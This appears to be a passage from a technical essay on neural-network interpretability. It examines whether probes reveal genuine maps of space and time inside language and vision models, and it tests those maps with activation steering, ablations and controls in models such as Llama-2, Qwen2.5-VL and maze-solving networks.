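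Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted positions and correlated the remainders. The correlation for latitude was 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. For historical figures, grouped by century, the correlation was 0.12 or lower for both language models and the averaged word vectors. Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting into the right country or century.

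A noisy map would also order places poorly within countries, however, because its errors may be as large as the countries. Suppose a probe reads a continuous map with errors that have nothing to do with borders, and that its predictions are neither too spread out nor too compressed. If a share $\eta^2$ of the variation lies between groups, the expected correlation within them is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2(1-\eta^2)}{1-R^2\eta^2}}$$

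In these data $\eta^2$ is 0.96 for latitude, 0.97 for longitude and 0.996 for year of death. The table compares the correlations this formula gives with those Barenholtz measured.

| Representation | Latitude: noisy map, measured | Longitude: noisy map, measured | Year of death: noisy timeline, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.19, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.05 | 0.06, 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34, 0.20 | 0.32, 0.12 | 0.10, 0.10 |
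| Llama-2-7B | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.12, 0.12 |

For year of death, the measured correlations match what a noisy timeline would give. Llama's median error is 95 years, so it could hardly order people within a century, and the low correlation within centuries is therefore no evidence that it sorts people by century. For places, the correlations for all three representations are lower than a noisy map would give. GloVe has less than a third of the expected correlation, and Llama has more than half. This shortfall supports a code organised partly by country.

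The activations also contain more information about position within countries than the ordinary probe picks up. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Using this information could improve the ordinary probe's fit only slightly, because at least 96% of the variation it had to predict lay between countries. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the information about position within countries is therefore absent from the static vectors, at least in a linear form.

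### Held-out continents and periods

Barenholtz also left out one continent at a time, as Gurnee and Tegmark had done with single countries. Every representation then did worse than always guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. Llama-2-7B had an $R^2$ of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the article vectors had −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas left out, Llama's median error in longitude was about 152 degrees.

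This is weaker evidence against a map than it seems. Without the Americas, the training data contain very few places at similar longitudes, so a linear probe could succeed only if longitude continued in a straight line through activation space. Modell's third well-predicted function of location suggests that the activations lie on a bent sheet instead, in which case the probe would fail even if the map were accurate everywhere.

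Holding out a period in the middle of history is a fairer test, because the probe trains on people from both before and after it. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out each in turn. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama, 133 for Pythia and 183 for GloVe. Over all five periods, $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama, 0.11 for Pythia and −0.27 for the article vectors. The article vectors had matched Llama on year of death under a random split, where the test and training people came from the same periods, so that split had hidden a real difference between them.

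None of this settles what larger models represent, since Llama-2-7B was the largest transformer that Barenholtz tested.

### Why text produces circles and curves

Static vectors contain so much geography and chronology partly because of a regularity in text. Karkada and colleagues build on earlier work showing that word-embedding algorithms approximately factorise a table of how often words occur together. The entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

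$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. Training finds vectors whose inner products approximate the table, so the pattern in the table determines the geometry of the vectors.

Suppose that for the twelve months the entry depends only on the number of months between them, counted the short way round the year. Call it $C(d)$ for months $d$ apart. Now multiply the table by a wave that goes round the year $n$ times:

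$$\sum_{j} C(j-i)\cos\frac{2\pi nj}{12} = \lambda_n\cos\frac{2\pi ni}{12}, \qquad \lambda_n = \sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi nd}{12}$$

The sine terms cancel because $C$ is the same forwards and backwards. The wave keeps its shape and changes only in height, so it is an eigenvector of the table, as is the matching sine wave. These waves are the principal components of the month vectors, and their sizes are proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_n}$.

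For example, let $C$ be 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for months two apart, 0.1 for months three apart and 0 beyond that. Then $\lambda_1 = 2.34$, $\lambda_2 = 1.10$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.40$. The cosine and sine with $n = 1$ place the months on a circle at intervals of 30 degrees and account for 52% of the variance between the months. The pair with $n = 2$ completes two cycles over the year and accounts for another 24%, which bends the curve into two more dimensions.

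Months in real text come close to the assumption. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how often pairs of months occurred together in 17 million words of Wikipedia. Using only the distance between two months, they could predict the entries of the co-occurrence table with an $R^2$ of 0.87.

The symmetry is only approximate, and exceptions to it distort the geometry. Karkada and colleagues found that the static vector for "may" is out of place because the word has a second meaning. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, the distortion faded once the prompt made clear that the word was a month. Years form an open curve instead of a circle, and in their Wikipedia embeddings the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years.

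Places on a map are unevenly spaced, so their components have no exact formula. Karkada and colleagues assumed that how often two US states occur together falls off with the distance between them, and computed the components numerically. The leading components vary slowly across the country, and those of word embeddings and Gemma-2-2B look similar. Karkada and colleagues made this comparison mostly by eye, and they left out Gemma's first component because it separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the others.

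### Months without their co-occurrences

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every entry for a pair of months in the table to zero, the value for unrelated words. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, which is slightly different, because they didn't change the text. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months, with "May" left out of the analysis, still formed a circle in the right order.

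Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so neighbouring months occur near many seasonal words at similar rates. A table of the twelve months and ten such words was enough to restore the months' order. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not restore it. The error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

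Karkada and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified vocabulary in which every word has a season. With $N$ such words, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$, but there are only 144 entries for pairs of months. Changing those entries therefore has almost no effect on the leading components when $N$ is large.

Deleting the sentences themselves would be a harder test, because it would also remove some of the evidence that links months to seasonal words, such as a sentence about skiing in December and January. The result still shows that the circle does not depend on direct comparisons between months. British spellings and "dengue" may carry information about where a place is, just as "ski" and "beach" carry information about the time of year.

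### Does this explain a map away?

The symmetry theory explains why a smooth curve alone is weak evidence of sophisticated processing. Word embeddings produce such curves without any layers that process context. But the theory also explains how a map can be learned from text. Nearby places share weather, history and institutions, so writers use similar words for them, and vectors that reflect these patterns will reflect distance too. A rat's place cells also depend on regularities in what the rat senses, and they still carry information about place.

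The night sky is an interesting case because most people rarely write about where stars are. Storan and colleagues examined the activations of Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, for 188 stars and constellations. The leading components of the activations resemble spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. In five of the seven models they examined, these components appear in the order the theory predicts, from broad patterns to finer ones.

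They then looked for the same pattern in text. How often two objects occurred together had almost no relation to their distance apart in the sky in 17 million words of Wikipedia, but it did have one in four star-gazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens. Embeddings computed from the guides matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 (chance was 0.22), against 0.92 for the language model (chance was 0.12). Simulations suggested that matching the language model would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind.

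This makes it plausible that the model learned positions in the sky from a small, specialised part of its training data. However, Storan and colleagues chose the guides from among 24 books because the guides' statistics already followed those positions, so part of the match comes from the selection. The theorems apply to word embeddings, and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that extending them to a language model's activations rests on an empirical premise.

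Besides the character count, the theory doesn't explain how a network tells which Paris a sentence is about. A word's co-occurrences are the same wherever it appears, so the network has to compute this from context. Borders may also break the symmetry. If places in the same country occur together more than their distance would predict, the co-occurrence table contains a block for each country, and the resulting vectors will jump between countries as well as vary smoothly. The shortfall within countries in Barenholtz's results fits this mixture.

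### Controls

An untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture and inputs, shows how much position information a probe can decode before any learning. One informal experiment used this baseline to test the hypothesis that a transformer keeps a feature in its residual stream only if predicting the next token requires it. In a maze, the next step towards a goal depends on the current cell and the goal, but not on the cell where the path began. Before training, the experimenter therefore published a prediction that, late in the path, a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one.

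The network was a 6-layer transformer trained on 100,000 mazes of 8 by 8 cells. On new mazes, a nonlinear probe scored 0.20 for the trained network and 0.05 for the untrained one. The gap of 0.15 was over the limit, so the prediction failed. To explain this, the experimenter later proposed that attention copies early tokens forward whether or not the network needs them. Training can therefore make a position more decodable even when the task does not require it.

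How high the score looks also depends on the baseline. A random guess among 64 cells would score about 0.016, and compared with that, even the untrained network would seem to encode some information about the starting cell. The experiment is limited because the network was tiny and the experimenter did not check whether the paths it generated were valid.

For a count, the analyst also has to control for the token's place in the sequence, because a running count tends to rise as the sequence goes on. In a second experiment, on web-server logs, the same experimenter predicted that a probe would not decode the number of large responses so far in a session. The probe beat the untrained baseline by 0.29, but part of that gap could come from the network encoding each token's place in the session. After a correction for this, the gap was 0.22, still well above the limit of 0.10.

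Static vectors are the baseline for names. The analyst should fit the same probe to them, with the same number of components and the same data split, and report the median error as well as $R^2$. For a vision network, the raw pixels can serve as the baseline.

A predictor given only the group shows how much of a score can come from coarse sorting. With a tuning-based probe, the analyst can make this comparison in bits. If a map has 100 equally likely squares and a country covers four of them, knowing the country leaves four equally likely squares and so supplies $\log_2(100/4) = 4.6$ bits. A probe that scores 4.6 bits on this map may therefore have found nothing beyond the country. The analyst can also compute the score within each country, using only its squares, and compare it with the score of a simulated noisy map.

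Holding out a whole continent is a poor test of a tuning-based probe, because the fitted curves would have no data there and the probe would fail whatever the network represented. A better test leaves out many small patches, each narrower than the bumps, so that the fitted curves have data on all sides of each gap. Some patches should lie across borders and others well inside a country. The error should be similar in both kinds of patch if the network's map is smooth, and larger at the borders if the network sorts places by country.

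## Does the network use the position that the probe reads?

A probe's score depends only on the activations and the true positions, so a probe can score as well on a network that ignores position as on one that relies on it. Suppose two units both have activation $x$ at position $x$, and the rest of the network uses only the second. A ridge probe gives them equal weight and recovers the position perfectly. Adding 10 to either unit raises the probe's estimate by 5, but the network's output changes only if the second unit is altered, and then it changes as if the position had moved by 10. More recordings would not reveal this difference, because the two activations are always equal on ordinary inputs. To find it, the analyst has to change one unit without changing the other.

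### What an intervention has to show

To test whether the network uses the position, the analyst should predict the specific output that an edit to the activations will produce. Seeing a different output is not enough, because a large change to a layer usually disrupts the output whatever its direction. For example, if the edit moves the represented year from 1970 to 1990, the model should answer 1990. One test of this kind replaced one character count with another in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

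The edit should also have a larger effect than control edits of the same size. If the analyst removes six dimensions, the control should remove six others. Random directions are a weak control, because in a layer of 4,096 units a random direction carries on average only 1/4,096 of the variance. Removing a direction that carries much more may do more damage for that reason alone, so controls with a similar share of the variance are better.

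The analyst also has to rule out that the edit improves the network's answers by strengthening a guess that the network would make without any information about position from the input. Repeating the edit on inputs that don't show the position tests for this.

The choice of direction also matters, because a probe's weight vector is usually not the direction in which activations move when the position changes. Like the decoder for the two voxels, a probe may give a large weight to a unit that carries only noise. Pushing activations along the probe's weights then changes that unit too, although a change of position never would.

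### A maze solver redirected by one activation

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) describes an early success. The network receives an image of a maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese, and chooses the mouse's next move. It has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. During training, the cheese was in the top-right region of the maze, and after training the mouse often heads there even when the cheese is elsewhere.

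A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each of which is a 16-by-16 map of the image. The researchers found eleven channels that track the cheese. In channel 55, for instance, activations are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. When they set one activation in this channel to a large positive value and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze.

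In a second test, the researchers checked what else several cheese-tracking channels might carry by replacing their activations with those from another random maze. The mouse behaved much as before if the cheese was at the same coordinates in both mazes, but its behaviour changed significantly if the coordinates differed. These channels therefore seem to pass mainly the cheese's position to the rest of the network. A probe could not have established this, since the cheese is visible in the image and convolutional layers tend to preserve the spatial layout of their input.

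The redirection worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less well elsewhere. In one of the three randomly generated mazes that the researchers show, it had little effect. They did not measure the success rate, and the upper right is the easiest target because the mouse already tends to go there. A fairer measurement would use random targets and compare channel 55 with a channel that does not track the cheese.

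Setting all of channel 55 to zero only slightly affected how strongly the mouse sought the cheese, probably because the other ten channels supplied the same information. Adding a false position to a channel can therefore show that the network uses it, even when zeroing the channel has little effect.

### Steering release years in Llama-2

Modell used the Manifold Probe to change Llama-2-7b's answers about when songs, films and books came out. At each of the model's 32 layers, Modell fitted a curve for the release year in three dimensions and then edited the activation at the last token of a work's title:

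$$a \leftarrow a + 100\,\phi(z)$$

Here $z$ is the target year and $\phi(z)$ is the point on the curve for that year. The test used 1,400 held-out works, 200 from each decade. Each work received 2,240 edits, one for each combination of 70 target years and 32 layers. The measure of success was the probability that the model would complete the prompt with a year within two years of the target.

The edits worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the work's actual release date. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Success also depended heavily on the target year. Modell gives the success rates only as graphs and describes them as showing "some success". The edits rarely stopped the model from answering with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

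The release year is about as easy to decode in the later layers as in the middle ones, but editing it in the later layers has no effect. This is probably because attention has already copied the year from the title to the later token where the model produces its answer. A probe that scores well at layer 20 would then be reading information that the model no longer uses, at least at the title.

Modell compared the edited runs with unedited ones, but not with runs edited using random vectors of the same length. This missing control matters less than it would if the result were only a drop in performance, because a random vector would be unlikely to produce the particular year the analyst chose. The edits for different target years also act as controls for one another.

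The factor of 100 is harder to interpret. In the probe's formulas, $\phi(z)$ is already the full difference between the average activation for year $z$ and the average over all years. Multiplying it by 100 keeps its direction but pushes the activation far beyond the curve. Still, a straight representation has only two directions from its centre, one towards early years and one towards late ones, so any success with the years in between must come from the curve's bends.

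Modell did not alter the activations for places to see whether the model's output changed, so the curved surface that the probe found for US locations may or may not affect what Llama-2 says about them.

### Why a straight line leaves the usual region

Steering a model usually means adding a multiple of one fixed vector to an activation, often the difference between two average activations. This moves the activation along a straight line, so if the averages lie on a curve, the line cuts across the inside of the curve.

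If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line between two days separated by an angle $\Delta$ is $\cos(\Delta/2)$ from the centre. Monday and Tuesday are 51 degrees apart, so their midpoint is at 0.90, close to the circle. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so their midpoint is at 0.22. An activation there is 0.81 from the nearest days and 1.22 from the furthest, so it resembles no day in particular. The point halfway along the circle from Monday to Thursday is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday.

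Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths between activations in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts asked which day comes four days after Monday, for example, or similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For each pair of answers, they then replaced the model's activation with 50 points along either the curve or the straight line between them.

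Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and around the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any day.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output distributions. They computed how far each steered output $p$ was from the nearest distribution $q$ on that curve:

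$$d(p, q) = -\log\sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical. The table gives its total along the path, averaged over pairs.

| Task | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a series of ordinary outputs, such as those leading from Thursday to Sunday, and searching for activations that would produce them. These activations followed the fitted curve much better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The search covered only 32 of the 64 principal components used to fit the curve, which made it easier for the activations to end up near the curve.

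This is good evidence that the activations control the answer and that straight lines pass through unusual states, but weaker evidence that the model computes with the curve. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and each average comes from prompts with the same answer, so inserting the Wednesday average would produce "Wednesday" even if the seven averages had no orderly arrangement. A harder test would compare the smooth curve with a route made of short straight segments from each day's average to the next. If that route did as well, the benefit would come from visiting the averages in order. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the output in their tasks is the variable itself, and they name steering of intermediate quantities as future work.

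In one experiment on physical position, they trained a small recurrent network to predict the next video frame in a simulation where a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. They then shifted the encoder's activation from its value at position −0.4 to its value at position 0.4. The predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when the activation followed the curve. When it followed the straight line, the car became blurred or its position ambiguous, and then it jumped to the end.

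The frames are the best evidence here. Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve. But they computed this network's "output distribution" over positions from how close the activation was to the average activation for each position. Both curves therefore come from the same activations, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

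Sarfati and colleagues made a similar comparison with Llama-3.2-1B on lists of normally distributed numbers. They edited last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300, moving them towards those for a mean of 700. They wanted the output to have a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line reached the target mean but made the output much too broad, while steering along the fitted curve mostly preserved the spread.

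The broadening is not inevitable. In the last layer, log-probabilities are a linear function of the activations, apart from a rescaling and a constant. Halfway along a straight line, the model should therefore roughly average the log-probabilities from the two ends. For exact normal distributions, the average is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(y-300)^2 + (y-700)^2}{2\cdot 100^2} = -\frac{(y-500)^2}{2\cdot 100^2} - 2$$

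which is the intended distribution. A possible explanation is that the model does not make distant numbers improbable enough. Under a normal distribution centred at 300, the number 700 should be about 3,000 times less likely than 300. If the model never made any number more than about 150 times less likely than the peak, the averaged log-probability at 300 and 700 would be only 0.5 lower than at 500, where it should be 2 lower. The output would then be far too broad.

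A model can also make broad predictions without steering, after the evidence changes. When Sarfati and colleagues switched a list's mean from 300 to 700 partway through, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Straight-line steering may therefore put the model in a state that occurs naturally, though not the one the analyst intended.

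They also steered with the linear field probe, using a smoothed path through its weight vectors. This kept the spread steady as the mean rose from 300 to 500, but not beyond 500.

### A correction that worked without the image

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows why an analyst should check the input. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, on where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. They sorted the questions by direction, gave the model two choices for each question, and trained linear probes to predict the right answer from the activation at the token where the model selects its answer.

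The probe was most accurate for above and below, at 94%, but the model answered questions about these relations correctly only 59% of the time. The model appears to encode this information but not use it when answering. Liao and colleagues then amplified the vertical signal in a band of middle-to-late layers, without any training, and the model's accuracy rose to 79%. Amplifying the signal in early layers had no effect.

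They repeated everything with the image replaced by a grey rectangle of the same size. In this table, the last two columns are gains from the correction in percentage points:

| Direction | Probe accuracy | Answers, real image | Answers, grey image | Gain, real image | Gain, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% | 3 | about 0 |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% | 21 | 19 |
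| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% | none | about 0 |

For above and below, the model did equally well when a grey rectangle replaced the image, and the correction helped almost as much as it did with the image. That improvement cannot come from visual knowledge the model had but wasn't using, because the rectangle contained no information about the scene. A real photograph from a different question had nearly the same effect as the rectangle, so the result is not due to a blank image being an unusual input.

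A fixed habit of answering "above", to which Liao and colleagues attribute the vertical signal, cannot fully explain it. The model did favour that answer, getting about 99% of the "above" questions right and 40% of the "below" questions. But if it had ignored both the image and the question, its accuracy would have averaged 50% over the two kinds of question, and it averaged 70% with the grey image. Favouring one answer also could not raise overall accuracy to 79%, since always answering "below" would score 69%. The rest must come from the wording of the questions. For example, a question about a lamp and a floor is easy to answer without looking at the image. Training the probe on activations from grey images would show how much of its 94% comes from the words.

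The size of the correction's benefit is a little uncertain because the paper gives two accounts of how the correction's strength was set, one using separate validation data and the other using the evaluation questions. The choice of strength does not explain the result of the comparison, since the same strength helped both with and without the image.

The questions about front and behind gave a different result. The model scored below chance with the image and closer to chance without it, so it was using something in the image, but incorrectly. Steering along the probe's depth signal also pushed the answers the wrong way. A network can therefore answer badly even when it uses the position that a probe reads. In a related model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the activations by about 180 degrees within the relevant plane raised accuracy on these questions from 21% to 77%.

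Liao and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in 14 models from six language-model families, except a small one that was near chance even on left and right. But the pattern depends on the type of question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the image correctly to judge which object was in front in photographs of objects on a table.

### Removing probe directions from a maze solver

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports a case where the directions that probes found seemed not to matter. The hierarchical reasoning model is a small transformer-based network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, a slow high-level one and a fast low-level one. Given a 30-by-30 maze, it has to mark a path from start to goal.

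Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on both states to predict properties of single cells, such as whether a cell is a wall or part of the path, and properties of the whole path, such as whether it connects the start to the goal. They then removed each probe's direction $\hat w$, a vector of length 1, from the state $z$:

$$z \leftarrow z - (z^\top\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Removing the probe directions changed the network's solutions only slightly, about as much as removing the same number of random directions. Setting a whole state to zero had a far larger effect. The share of mazes with a valid path fell from 93.5% to 61.0% when the high-level state was zeroed, and to 85.0% when the low-level state was.

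Accuracy overstates how well the probes for whole-path properties work. The probe for whether a path is valid was 96% accurate on the high-level state and 92% accurate on the low-level state. But the network finds a valid path in about 93% of mazes, so always guessing "valid" would be about as accurate if the probe's mazes had the same mix. A direction that carries so little information is unlikely to be one the network uses. The network also has no obvious need to represent whether its path is valid, and the analyst can't predict how removing that information would change the path.

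The null result has other possible explanations, even for the properties of single cells. The state has 512 dimensions per cell, and if several directions carry the same information, removing one leaves the others. The network also adds the original maze back in at every low-level update, so it can restore some of the removed information. The analyst can check whether a removal worked by training a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe still succeeds, the network could have used the remaining information too.

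Swapping states between mazes reveals more than setting them to zero. From the fifth update onwards, Rodrigues and Kang replaced the low-level state with one from another maze, which made valid paths 43 to 56 percentage points less common. Setting the same state to zero for a single update had reduced them by at most 4.5 points. The network can perhaps rebuild a missing state from the maze, but a state from the wrong maze misleads it, as a false cheese location misled the mouse. The swap shows that the low-level state matters, but not that position in particular does, because it changes everything in the state at once.

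They also looked for important directions with sparse autoencoders. Removing the 50 most active features reduced valid paths by 3.0 points, and removing 50 random features reduced them by 3.4. The features matter more than the probe directions did, but the most active ones matter no more than random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the state, but a feature's activity may also be a poor guide to its importance.

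### A grid learned in context

In all these cases the network had learned about position in training, but Park and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a map that it could learn only from the prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a 4-by-4 grid and generated a random walk that always stepped to a neighbouring word. The model read the walk and predicted the next word. After many steps, it gave most of its probability to the current word's neighbours.

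Park and colleagues also averaged the late-layer activations for each word and plotted the first two principal components. The 16 averages formed a grid like the one used to generate the walk. This arrangement appeared shortly before the accuracy rose quickly, so they proposed that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this lets it predict the next word.

Other researchers have since offered a simpler explanation based on two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the activation of the word after it. An induction head then finds earlier occurrences of the current word and copies what came next. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Successive words in the walk are always neighbours, so this copying always gives a valid answer without the model needing to represent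 the grid.

The same mechanism could produce the grid in the plot. If so, the activation for "apple" mixes "apple" with the word before it, which is always a neighbour. The average over many visits is then "apple" plus an even mixture of its neighbours.

A ring of eight words makes the effect easy to calculate. Give each word a random vector $v_i$, and add the average of its two neighbours:

$$m_i = v_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{i-1} + v_{i+1})$$

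As in the calculation for the months, waves around the ring keep their shape, and this step multiplies a wave with $n$ cycles by $1 + \cos(2\pi n/8)$, which is 1.71 for one cycle, 1 for two, 0.29 for three and 0 for four. Before mixing, all the waves are about equally strong, and the two with one cycle account for about 29% of the variance between words. After mixing, they account for about 73% and become the leading principal components, so a plot of those components shows the ring. On a square grid, the patterns that vary most slowly run from left to right and from top to bottom, so the plot shows a grid. The researchers confirmed this in a simulation, where a single round of mixing turned 16 random vectors into a recognisable grid.

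They then tested the explanation in Llama-3.1-8B by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero.

| Heads set to zero | Predictions | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32 strongest induction heads | Much worse, but still improving with context | Still present |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | Much worse, and no longer improving | Disrupted |
| 32 random other heads | Slightly worse | Not reported |

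The first row counts against the original account, because the predictions got worse even though the grid remained. The grid alone is therefore not enough for good predictions. The second row fits both accounts, since removing the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and the predictions. Individual activations also looked like mixtures. For example, when "math" followed "plane", the activation tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

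The simpler explanation doesn't account for one fact, as its proponents acknowledge: the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Real heads also transform what they copy, and other layers process it further, so one round of mixing leaves out most of what the model does.

Wurgaft and colleagues' steering experiments seem to favour the original account. They used a 5-by-5 grid, fitted a curved sheet to the words' average activations and moved the activation along that sheet. The model's predictions shifted smoothly across the grid, and moving in one direction on the sheet changed one grid coordinate while leaving the other almost unchanged. When they moved the activation in a straight line instead, the predictions again jumped.

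However, both accounts predict much of this result. The average activation for a word identifies the word, and in a late layer it probably also contains the model's predictions for the next word. Replacing it with the average for another word should therefore make the model predict that other word's neighbours, whether or not the model used the grid to compute those predictions. The sheet describes how the predictions are arranged, but the copying heads could still produce them.

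Separating the accounts requires a task that copying cannot solve. For example, an experimenter could leave out every step between two adjacent words and test whether, after either word, the model still assigns the other a higher probability than a distant word. Copying alone would not produce this preference, but heads that fail to distinguish words with similar activations could. Questions about directions or distances on the grid would be harder to answer by copying, and here the evidence so far weighs against the model using a map. Lepori and colleagues (2026) report that models encode the layout behind such walks but use it poorly for further spatial reasoning.
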